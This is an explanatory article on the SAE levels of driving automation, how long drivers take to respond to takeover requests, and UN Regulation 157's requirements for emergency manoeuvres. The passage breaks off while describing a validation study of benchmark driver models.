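# Human takeover as a safety backstop in automated driving, and its limits

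## What is fallback in automated driving, and who is supposed to perform it?

An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all the driving for a sustained period, including steering, braking, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. No such system can handle every situation. A sensor can fail, a tyre can burst, or heavy rain can start on a road where the engineers approved the system only for fair weather. A person or the system must then continue the trip by other means or bring the vehicle to a safe stop, and engineers call this response the fallback. In some vehicles, it is performed by a person in the driver's seat, who may have been reading until the system sounded an alert. In others, such as taxis with nobody at the wheel, the system must perform it alone.

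The vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aerospace industries. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the industry calls J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels and defines the related terms. SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014 and wrote the April 2021 edition jointly with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. A newer edition, published under the same title in September 2026, has plainer one-line descriptions of the levels, with a caution that those lines are not the definitions. Both editions name ways of dividing the work between people and machines, but neither sets safety requirements or covers whether a given division is a good idea.

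### The driving task and the conditions for it

Driving involves some decisions that nobody expects an automated driving system to make. SAE International therefore separates strategic effort (whether to travel, where and by which route) from tactical effort, such as deciding to overtake or choosing a speed, and from operational effort, the split-second corrections of wheel and pedals. The dynamic driving task consists of the tactical and operational parts. It has six subtasks:

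1. steering;
2. accelerating and braking;
3. monitoring the road, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response;
4. carrying out that response;
5. planning manoeuvres;
6. making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn, signals and gestures.

J3016 groups monitoring the road and responding to it under the term "object and event detection and response". A system that steers and brakes smoothly but misses some kinds of obstacle performs only part of the driving task, and a person has to do the rest.

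Every driving automation system below Level 5 also has an operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions for which its engineers designed it. SAE's examples include a system for motorways with slow traffic, fair weather and good lane markings, and a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A vehicle can leave its domain because conditions change, even if it stays on the same road. In a third SAE example, a motorway system needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system continues by using a digital map and the vehicle ahead. When they fade again for longer, it alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over. From Level 3 upwards, the system itself must detect when conditions no longer suit its design.

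### Who does what at each level

| Level | Name in the 2021 edition | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (one of the two each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
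| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who then becomes the driver | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The term "automated driving system" covers only Levels 3 to 5. A Level 2 car may keep its lane and following distance for an hour without help, but the person in the seat is still driving, because the system has only a limited ability to detect and respond to hazards. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told SAE International in a 2021 interview that General Motors' Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving, and Tesla's Autopilot were both Level 2. Waymo's robotaxis are the familiar example of Level 4, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) starts from them to ask what Level 5 would require. "Unlimited"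 at Level 5 means every road and all weather that a typically skilled driver could manage, so a flooded road or a white-out snowstorm would still stop a Level 5 car.

In the table, only the fallback changes between Levels 3 and 4. The one-line descriptions in the 2026 edition show this more clearly than the old names did. SAE International describes Level 3 as "human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", and says that human driving at Level 4 is "not needed to mitigate risk".

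A level applies to the feature that is running, so one car can have several. It might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature that parks the car after everyone has got out. There are no levels in between, although suppliers advertise "Level 2-Plus". Wendling objected to that label because the person in the driver's seat either has to keep paying attention or does not.

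### What sets off the fallback, and how it ends

One trigger for fallback is a malfunction, in the automation or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving task. Examples include a failed camera and a burst tyre. A brief lapse by a Level 2 system does not count if it only reflects the limits of the design, because the driver is there to catch such lapses. The other trigger is leaving the operational design domain, which can happen even when nothing is wrong with the car. For example, the motorway may end, or a traffic jam may clear when the feature works only in jams.

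How a fallback ends depends on who performs it. A person may be able to keep driving. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 traffic-jam system that encounters a crash scene it cannot handle. The system issues a takeover request (SAE calls it a "request to intervene"), and the user takes over, steers around the crash and continues. If the trip cannot or should not continue, the person brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. An automated driving system that performs the fallback can only bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. In SAE's example, a Level 4 vehicle in a city centre has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. The definition of a minimal risk condition also includes stopping in the lane of travel, though it is disputed whether that should count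 as minimal risk.

Driving and fallback are separate abilities in J3016, and a system can have one without the other. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, an entry in a European glossary, gives the same distinction as current consensus. It can look like hair-splitting, since pulling over is easier than crossing a city. But ordinary driving takes place with working sensors, computers and power, whereas a fallback may have to succeed just after one of these has gone. That calls for spare equipment. SAE's Level 4 examples include a vehicle that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to reach a stop, and one that switches to a redundant computing module when the first fails. (If the damage is so great that the automated driving system no longer functions at all, a cruder failure mitigation strategy may halt the vehicle in its path.)

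The vehicle also needs somewhere to stop. A Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself when there is a clear shoulder, but Wendling pointed out to SAE International that the failure may happen on a bridge without one. Because the car cannot guarantee that it will reach a minimal risk condition every time, it stays at Level 3, however often it succeeds.

A system's level is therefore a poor guide to how well it drives. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades because very little can get in their way. A Level 3 car that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, yet it still needs a person to perform the fallback.

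### One failed radar at three levels

Suppose a car is following a lorry on a motorway when the radar that detects objects ahead stops working properly. SAE International uses a failed radar sensor as an example for Level 3. The Level 2 and Level 4 versions below are invented, and apply J3016's division of roles to the same fault.

At Level 2 the person in the seat is driving and should already have their eyes on the lorry. The system may detect the fault, display a warning and switch itself off all at once, as SAE describes for a camera failure at Level 1. It may also give no warning. Wendling told SAE International that Super Cruise does not guarantee an alert whenever something goes wrong, so it has a camera aimed at the driver's face to enforce attention. Either way, the driver sees the gap to the lorry shrinking, brakes and takes over the whole task. The design allows no grace period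 because it assumes the driver never stopped watching.

At Level 3 the person may be reading. The sequence then runs as follows:

1. The system detects that it can no longer reliably pick out objects in the car's path.
2. It issues a takeover request.
3. It goes on driving for several seconds and reduces speed meanwhile.
4. The person puts the book down, looks up, works out what the traffic is doing and takes the controls.
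5. The system disengages. The person is now the driver, and either continues by hand or stops somewhere safe.

The later steps all depend on the system first detecting the failure. In a silent failure, the system does not detect the problem, so it issues no takeover request and the person has no reason to look up.

At Level 4, the person may be asleep in the back seat, or the car may be empty. When the system detects a fault, it relies on its remaining sensors, slows down, moves to the shoulder, stops and calls for assistance. If somebody is sitting behind a steering wheel, the system may prompt that person to drive, but it still stops the car if that person does not respond. Remote assistance, in which an employee elsewhere provides guidance, does not change the level, because the system still does the driving.

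### "At least several seconds"

Of the three cars, only the Level 3 car depends for its safety on someone who is free to look away from the road. It therefore matters how long the car keeps driving after the takeover request, but J3016 is vague on this. SAE International specifies "at least several seconds" and gives no figure. Elsewhere in the same document, it requires the request to come early enough for the user to respond appropriately. The two requirements agree only if several seconds is enough time, which a definition cannot establish. In five seconds, for example, a car at 108 kilometres per hour travels 150 metres.

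Wendling told SAE International that handing over control in the middle of an emergency "doesn't make sense". In her account of Level 3, the vehicle has to manage all safety-critical and time-critical situations itself and only then hand control to the user, a principle she said Germany had already written into law. If a child runs into the road, a Level 3 car should therefore brake without waiting for the user, and it should request a takeover only for problems that can wait a few seconds.

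### The person who need not watch

J3016 calls the person at Level 3 the fallback-ready user. This person is properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle, and is receptive to takeover requests and to evident failures of the vehicle. Receptivity is the ability to turn one's attention reliably and appropriately to a stimulus. SAE International distinguishes it from monitoring by comparing it to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without having monitored the alarm beforehand. By contrast, someone driving with adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, must monitor both the road and the feature and must not wait for an alert.

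At Level 3, the fallback-ready user has to notice some faults in the car without any alert. When a front tyre bursts, the car pulls hard to one side, and the user should feel it and head for the shoulder whether or not a takeover request arrives. The user is also expected to respond to a broken suspension part, since the system may not monitor the suspension at all. SAE expects no reaction when the glass falls out of a door mirror, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect the system's driving.

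The fire alarm analogy explains receptivity well enough, but taking over a car is harder than leaving a building. The fallback-ready user has to make sense of traffic they have not been following and then control a moving car in it, all within the few seconds that the system keeps driving.

### Expected roles and real people

J3016 assigns all these roles by design, according to what the manufacturer expects of the user, regardless of what the user actually does. SAE International says that a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control engaged "still has the role of driver", and the 2026 edition repeats the point. Similarly, a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep in the driver's seat is still the fallback-ready user. This is in tension with the definition, which requires the fallback-ready user to be receptive. The sensible way to reconcile the two is to read the term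 as the name of an assigned role, which a sleeping person still has but cannot perform.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what it designed the feature to do, and SAE accepts that no practical set of tests could conclusively identify that level. A Level 3 label therefore means that the design needs a qualified, awake person who will respond in time, but it isn't evidence that such a person is in the seat on a given trip. Driver monitoring, with cameras and other sensors, can provide some of that evidence, and SAE considers it useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3. Experiments with drivers are needed to find out whether an attentive and willing person can respond quickly enough.

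## How long do drivers need to take back control?

On average, an able, awake driver steers or brakes a little under three seconds after a takeover request. Researchers have measured this interval, called the takeover time, in more than a hundred experiments. In most of them, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads, watches a film or plays a game while the car drives itself. Then an alert sounds, often because a crashed car blocks the lane ahead, and a computer records how long the volunteer takes to respond. The experimenter also sets the time budget, which is how long the driver has to take control after the request.

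### From the alert to a steady car

A driver who has been reading must do several things before the car is safely under control:

1. notice the alert;
2. put down the book;
3. look up at the road;
4. work out what the traffic is doing;
5. choose an action, such as braking or changing lanes;
6. carry it out;
7. steady the car, so that it holds its lane and keeps its distance.

Drivers do not always go through these steps in order. Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues found in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* that the timing and order of the actions varied from person to person. A driver may grip the wheel before understanding anything about the traffic. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers with better situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what was happening around the car, looked up and pressed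 the mode switch sooner, but this awareness added little to the explanation of their takeover times.

Part of the delay is physical. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from a non-driving task to the controls than to perceive the alert and think about it.

Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate control input. Researchers usually define this as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026). Published takeover times are therefore always shorter than the time the driver needs to steady the car.

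### What 129 studies found

The standard reference is the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. They sought every available experiment, including those in theses and conference posters, and kept 129 studies from 2000 to 2018 in which people took over from automation at Level 2 or higher. The studies, with 4,556 participants, supplied 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

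The shortest and longest average times come from very different tasks. In one experiment, drivers averaged 0.87 seconds, but they only had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared. The drivers who averaged 19.8 seconds had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which gives the best evidence of cause because only one thing changes. They correlated conditions with takeover times across all the studies. They also fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of comparison. The model predicts the natural logarithm of the average takeover time, so each condition multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. For example, holding a device has a coefficient of 0.231, which means it lengthens the takeover by about 26% (e^0.231 ≈ 1.26).

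The baseline in the table below is a driver using Level 3 or higher automation who is doing a visual task with their hands free. The driver hears an alert, has an urgent problem ahead (usually a collision at most 8 seconds away) and does not have to account for other traffic.

| Change from the baseline | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Low urgency (no collision in prospect, or one at least 15 s away) | 3.43 s |
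| Medium urgency (for example, a collision 8 to 15 s away) | 2.75 s |
| Device in the hand | 2.71 s |
| No sound in the alert | 2.66 s |
| Other traffic to allow for | 2.58 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 or above | 1.62 s |

Urgency has the largest effect on takeover time. Within experiments, drivers with a long time budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over than drivers with a short one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this more to motivation than to ability, since drivers with time to spare use it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. A slow takeover in a calm situation therefore does not prove that the driver could not have been faster.

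Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time in within-experiment comparisons, whereas a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Sound and vibration alerts each shortened takeover time by 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual alert, though each estimate rests on at most five studies. The advantage is unsurprising, as a person looking at a phone can easily miss a light on the dashboard.

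Practice also makes drivers much faster. They took over one second faster the second time than the first. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under several conditions, so many published averages include drivers who had just practiced. The owner of a Level 3 car might go months before getting a first urgent request.

Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people aged about 20 with people aged about 70. Older drivers have slower simple reactions, but they may make up for it by driving more cautiously and becoming less absorbed in other tasks. The studies included few people over 80.

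### What the newer reviews change

The experiments tabulated by Liang and colleagues recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds to take over. The recommendations vary partly because researchers judged success differently. One team wanted takeovers to be both safe and efficient and settled on 10 seconds. Another asked older people whether they preferred 15 or 45 seconds, and they chose 45.

The review proposes splitting the budget in two:

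time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left in the budget after the first control input, in which the driver brakes, changes lanes and steadies the car. Liang and colleagues subtracted reported takeover times from recommended budgets and got an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. By this estimate, drivers need most of the budget after they are counted as having taken over.

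Even 6 seconds may be too low. In eight of the eleven experiments in the table, the recommended budget was as long as or longer than the longest one tested, so the researchers could not tell whether more time would have helped further. However, the review argues that budgets can also be too long, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. It proposes an inverted-U relation between budget and outcome, but this is a hypothesis that the review does not fit to data.

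NRSO, the road safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens, summarises a review by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis of 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3. The review includes a meta-regression, a statistical model that relates differences between studies to their results. Sekadakis's *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving* gives the equation. Each extra second of time budget adds 0.11 seconds to the average takeover time, which agrees with the older work. A head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, reduces the average by 0.93 seconds.

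Other terms in the Athens equation contradict Zhang and colleagues' findings. In the equation, urgent situations lengthen takeovers by 2.3 seconds, heavier traffic shortens them, and each year of average age adds 0.034 seconds, or about 1.7 seconds over fifty years. Zhang and colleagues' analysis is more convincing on age. They also found slower takeovers in studies with older participants, but the difference did not hold up when one experiment compared both age groups, which suggests that older people had taken part in different kinds of experiment. Direct comparisons also support Zhang and colleagues on traffic. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. The two analyses may disagree about urgency partly because they define it differently, since Zhang and colleagues defined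 it largely by the time budget, while the Athens equation has a separate term for the budget.

### Why the average misleads

Crashes come from the drivers who are slowest to take back control, so an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds doesn't show that every driver has enough time. That average is well below the 7 seconds that experimenters most often allow, and the 10 seconds that Mercedes-Benz and UN Regulation 157 allow, but a driver who needs 12 seconds would run out of time under either limit.

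Takeover times vary more when the average is longer. Across 397 groups of drivers, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average takeover time and its standard deviation. Conditions that slow the typical driver therefore tend to produce more very slow drivers. Takeover times are also skewed to the right, because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but some people take very long. In one experiment, individual drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing urgent was happening (cited in Wang and Zhou, 2026, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*).

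An invented example shows how much the tail matters. Suppose that takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and that they follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. The bell curve of the logarithms then has these parameters:

- variance: σ² = ln(1 + 2²/3²) ≈ 0.368, so σ ≈ 0.606
- mean: μ = ln 3 − σ²/2 ≈ 0.915

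Half of the drivers respond within e^0.915 ≈ 2.5 seconds. The share that misses a budget of t seconds is the area under a standard bell curve above z = (ln t − μ)/σ. For 7 seconds, z is 1.70 and about 4.5% of drivers are too late. For 10 seconds, z is 2.29 and the share falls to about 1.1%, or about 11,000 in every million requests. Reducing that to one in a million would take a budget of about 45 seconds.

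The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution and its standard deviation. If takeover times followed a bell curve instead of a log-normal distribution, with the same mean and standard deviation, only about 230 drivers in a million would take longer than 10 seconds. If the distribution stayed log-normal but the standard deviation fell to 1 second, the number would be about 50. Single experiments often report standard deviations between 1 and 1.5 seconds for averages near 3 seconds, but each tests one situation at a time, while a fleet of cars would encounter all of those situations.

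A log-normal distribution is a reasonable guess for takeover times. *Real-Time Estimation of the Distribution of Brake Response Times* (2014) notes that virtually every study of reaction times has found a right-skewed distribution, and that several found the log-normal a good fit. But the evidence mostly concerns ordinary drivers within the normal range, and the same distribution does not apply to someone who has fallen asleep. Experimenters also tend to leave people who never respond out of the average, which makes responses look faster than they should. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

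The example is also generous in counting drivers as on time if they touch the controls just before the budget runs out. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate. If everyone in the invented example needed those 4 seconds, a 10-second budget would leave 6 seconds for the takeover itself, and 7.4% of drivers would be too late. With a 7-second budget, 38% would be too late. A late takeover does not always lead to a crash, since the car may slow down or stop by itself. But the calculation leaves out silent failures, in which the driver gets no request.

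### Quick responses and good ones

A driver who wrenches the wheel after one second has taken over quickly but not necessarily well, so researchers also look at what the car did next. They record how hard it braked, how sharply it turned, how far it strayed in its lane and whether it hit anything. They also calculate the time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Some add questionnaires about stress, workload and perceived risk.

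Liang and colleagues counted 38 such indicators and found no accepted standard. Researchers disagree even about time to collision. Some treat a large minimum value as a sign of a good takeover, while others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which they find unnatural and uncomfortable.

NRSO reports that Sekadakis and Yannis found shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, more weaving and a moderate increase in crashes. Haste is probably only part of the reason, because an emergency forces drivers both to respond quickly and to manoeuvre hard. Experiments that vary how much notice drivers get are more informative. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice, but reacted most safely and with the least effort when given 7 seconds.

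Data from public roads show that danger can grow after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems and studied 6,206 in which the driver kept following the lane or the car ahead. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

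The reason is partly simple mechanics. Let s be the gap, c the closing speed and b the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed. Wang and Zhou show that the time to collision changes at the rate

−1 + s·b/c²

The time to collision keeps falling until the driver's braking deceleration, b, exceeds c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. In a made-up example with a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds, and the driver must brake at more than 2.5 metres per second squared before it starts to rise. A light touch on the brake pedal counts as a takeover but does not slow the car enough to make the time to collision rise.

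These were Level 2 drivers, who were supposed to be watching the road and usually decided for themselves when to take over. They also took over because something was already going wrong, so the 78.5% figure does not measure the harm caused by handing over control. Still, a Level 3 driver who has been reading has to do the same braking with less knowledge of the traffic.

### Better alerts and longer budgets

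Once an alert has sound or vibration, further refinements do little to shorten the average takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found almost no gain from alerts that indicate where the hazard is, although such alerts might still help drivers choose the right response. They recommended training drivers and building sensors that see further ahead rather than inventing more kinds of alert.

Sekadakis tested a more elaborate interface in a simulator, combining visual, audible and touch signals with eye-tracking and adapting its feedback to the driver. Drivers recognised the request sooner but then took longer to take over. However, they had fewer encounters with a small time to collision, so judging the interface by takeover time alone would have been misleading.

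Another idea is to give more time to drivers who need it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, studied 57 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself at 100 kilometres per hour on a two-lane motorway while the driver did a memory task. When a crash ahead was 7 seconds away, three beeps and a message told the driver to take over and steer around it. Each driver did this nine times, with three traffic densities and three levels of memory-task difficulty.

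No drivers crashed, but dense traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and smaller safety margins. Drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, and those who had 5 to 6 seconds left after their first input did best overall. A rule based on the drivers' stated preferences takes the predicted takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one with a prediction of 5 seconds would get 10.30. The rule estimated the drivers' preferred budgets with an average error 13% lower than that of a fixed 7-second budget.

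This is weak evidence for adaptive budgets. Every driver had the same 7 seconds, so those with 6 seconds to spare were those who had responded within 1 second. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of more time from that of being quick to respond. The team also scored its rule on how well it matched preferences, not on whether it prevented crashes, and no driver experienced a budget that changed. In practice, the car would need to predict each driver's takeover time before issuing the request, and to detect the obstacle earlier. At 100 kilometres per hour, a budget of 10.3 seconds requires about 286 metres of warning, compared with 194 metres for 7 seconds.

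Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested peppermint scent as a takeover reminder in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*. Their 18 participants, with an average age of 23, spent 20 minutes in a simulator of monotonous automated driving, with no task except watching the road. Two to four minutes later, a beep signaled them to take over because a stationary vehicle was in their lane. The beep came either alone, at the same time as a cue for an experimenter to spray the scent, or 3 seconds after that cue.

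| Arrangement | Average takeover time | Collisions | Reported smelling the scent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.78 s (9 trials) | 6 of 12 | None |
| Scent cue with the beep | 3.18 s (11 trials) | 7 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Scent cue 3 s before the beep | 2.12 s (6 trials) | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The experiment provides no good reason to credit the early scent for its apparently better results. Only two of the eight drivers noticed the smell. Technical problems left 33 of the planned 54 trials usable. Each arrangement was also tested in a different version of the scenario, which may account for the differences. Wang and colleagues claim no causal effect. Drivers rated the simultaneous scent and beep as most effective, although it had the highest collision rate.

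The collisions are more informative than the peppermint results. Drivers crashed in 16 of the 33 trials, even though they had practised a takeover, had no phone or book to put down and responded in 2 to 4 seconds on average. The researchers describe the scenario as a demanding stress case, so the crash rate is not an estimate of how often Level 3 takeovers would fail on the road.

### From the simulator to the road

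Simulators let researchers stage dangers that would be unacceptable in real traffic, which is why Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed their use in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*. Only 5 of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car. People in a simulator cannot get hurt, so they may respond less urgently than on a road. Participants also know that they are in an experiment, which Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, and this probably biases the results in the opposite direction. Someone who has signed up for a takeover study, practised the procedure and heard the alert an hour ago is expecting another one. It is unclear which bias is larger, though comparisons between conditions, such as holding a phone and having free hands, should be less affected by both than the takeover times themselves.

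Evidence from real roads is more encouraging, but there isn't much of it. In a real-traffic study by Pipkorn and colleagues, thirty people each received four takeover requests after five or six minutes of automated driving. All of them switched off the automation within 10 seconds. Where they were looking when the request came mattered more than how often they had taken over before. For 38% of the requests, they were already looking at the road ahead.

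Seeing no misses in 120 requests does not rule out that a few drivers respond dangerously late. If 1.1% of drivers missed the 10-second budget, as in the invented example, there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing no misses in 120 requests. To detect failures that occur once in many thousands of requests, researchers would need records from large fleets of Level 3 cars in ordinary use.

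Such records would also have to come from ordinary drivers. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers and calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably testers watching for faults, which makes their times a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

Other on-road and test-track studies have used small groups. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (2023) followed 20 drivers through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, using the Wizard of Oz method, in which people simulate the automation. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues had 17 people drive through a road-work zone on a test track twice in manual driving, once after a short period of automation and once after a long one. In a doctoral thesis on realistic tests of this kind, Pipkorn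 concludes that earlier research exaggerated how severe the effects of automation are. When the request to take over came before the hazard appeared, people generally drove about as well as they did without automation. But several kept looking mainly away from the road just after the request, when they were already responsible for the car.

These good results depend mainly on advance notice. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza also found, in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving*, that earlier requests led to safer responses to conflicts. A car can give an early request for a motorway exit or for road works on its map, but not for a hazard it has not yet detected.

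## Which emergencies are over before a person could act?

A takeover request helps only if the danger is still several seconds away when the alert sounds. When another car cuts in sharply or a pedestrian steps into the road, the collision may be only a second or two away by the time any sensor could detect the movement. A burst tyre or a computer failure can immediately make a car unfit to drive, leaving no time for an orderly handover. If the system fails without detecting the fault, it doesn't alert the driver at all.

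### Stopping from 130 kilometres per hour

A car covers ground at full speed until the brakes come on, and then covers more while it slows down:

distance needed = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

In a hypothetical case, a car is travelling at 130 kilometres per hour, or 36.1 metres per second, when a stationary obstacle comes into view 130 metres ahead. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 108.7 metres, whether a person or a computer applies the brakes. That leaves 21.3 metres in which to react, which the car covers in 0.59 seconds.

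| Time before braking starts | Distance needed to stop | Result with an obstacle 130 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 127 m | Stops 3 m short |
| 1 s | 145 m | Hits it at 48 km/h |
| 2 s | 181 m | Hits it at 89 km/h |
| 3 s | 217 m | Hits it at 116 km/h |
| 3.6 s or more | At least 239 m | Hits it at 130 km/h |

Three seconds is close to the average takeover time for able, awake drivers. A driver who takes that long hits the obstacle with 80% of the car's original kinetic energy. Stopping in the 21.7 metres that remain would take a deceleration of about 30 metres per second squared, which is three times the acceleration of gravity and far beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. To stop in time, the driver would have to brake within 0.59 seconds, and even an unusually quick person cannot put down a book, look up and brake that fast.

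The car could slow down while it waits for the person, but if it can brake for the obstacle, waiting serves no purpose. SAE International's J3016 treats responses to urgent hazards as part of an automated driving system's normal operation, so a sudden hazard inside the design domain does not trigger a fallback. In a car with a human driver, automatic emergency braking is a separate safety aid, which J3016 leaves out of its levels because it acts only for a moment. At Levels 3 to 5, the same braking is part of the system's driving task.

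### The emergency manoeuvre in UN Regulation 157

J3016 does not specify how well the system must brake. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets requirements for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour. These systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic.

The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. The obstacle in the invented case just meets this definition, because stopping within 130 metres would require braking at 5.02 metres per second squared, even with no delay. The system must then perform an emergency manoeuvre. It brakes as hard as necessary, up to the car's full capability, and may also swerve. It may cross a lane marking only if its sensors cover the front, sides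 and rear well enough and swerving is at least as safe as braking. Once the danger has passed, the system continues driving.

The driver gets a visual signal that the emergency manoeuvre is happening, but has no part in it. If the driver tries to take over during the manoeuvre, the rules allow the system to delay switching off until the risk of collision has gone. They also allow it to weaken or block driver input that would itself cause an imminent collision.

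At any speed at which it operates, the system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. It must also avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 kilometres per hour, but only when the car is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour or less. At higher speeds, it only has to have strategies to make a collision less likely. A person walking at 5 kilometres per hour takes about 1.3 seconds to get from the edge of a 3.5-metre lane to its middle, so an average takeover would come too late at any of these car speeds if the pedestrian's first step were the first warning.

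The rule for cut-ins is a formula. The car must avoid the collision if

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment when the other vehicle's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The other vehicle must be travelling more slowly and at a steady speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Multiplying both sides by the closing speed turns this into the stopping-distance formula again, with 0.35 seconds in the place of the reaction time.

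Suppose the automated car is travelling at 130 kilometres per hour and the other car pulls in at 100. The closing speed is 8.3 metres per second, and the regulation requires the system to avoid a collision whenever the gap is more than 8.7 metres. A person who took three seconds to start braking would need a gap of 30.8 metres. At gaps between those two distances, the car must prevent crashes that an ordinary takeover could not.

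### A benchmark driver with eyes on the road

United Nations Regulation 157 cannot list every hazard, so where it gives no specific rule, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The regulation offers two computer models of such a driver as guidance. They divide traffic situations into preventable ones, in which the car should avoid a crash, and unpreventable ones. The European Commission's *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that in an unpreventable situation, the system can only make the crash less severe.

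The simpler model handles a cut-in as follows:

1. The other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The model driver spends 0.4 seconds judging the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
4. The deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times gravity, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

The model brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. Its total delay of 1.15 seconds fits a driver who is already watching the other car. A Level 3 user who is reading needs more than twice as long on average, so the regulation's benchmark is a more attentive driver than the one in the seat. That benchmark is right if the system has to handle the emergency alone.

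*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) examines whether the model is good enough for this purpose. The researchers tested both models on 38 real cut-ins from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. All were near-crashes in which the driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event from video, removed the driver's braking and let a model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a collision.

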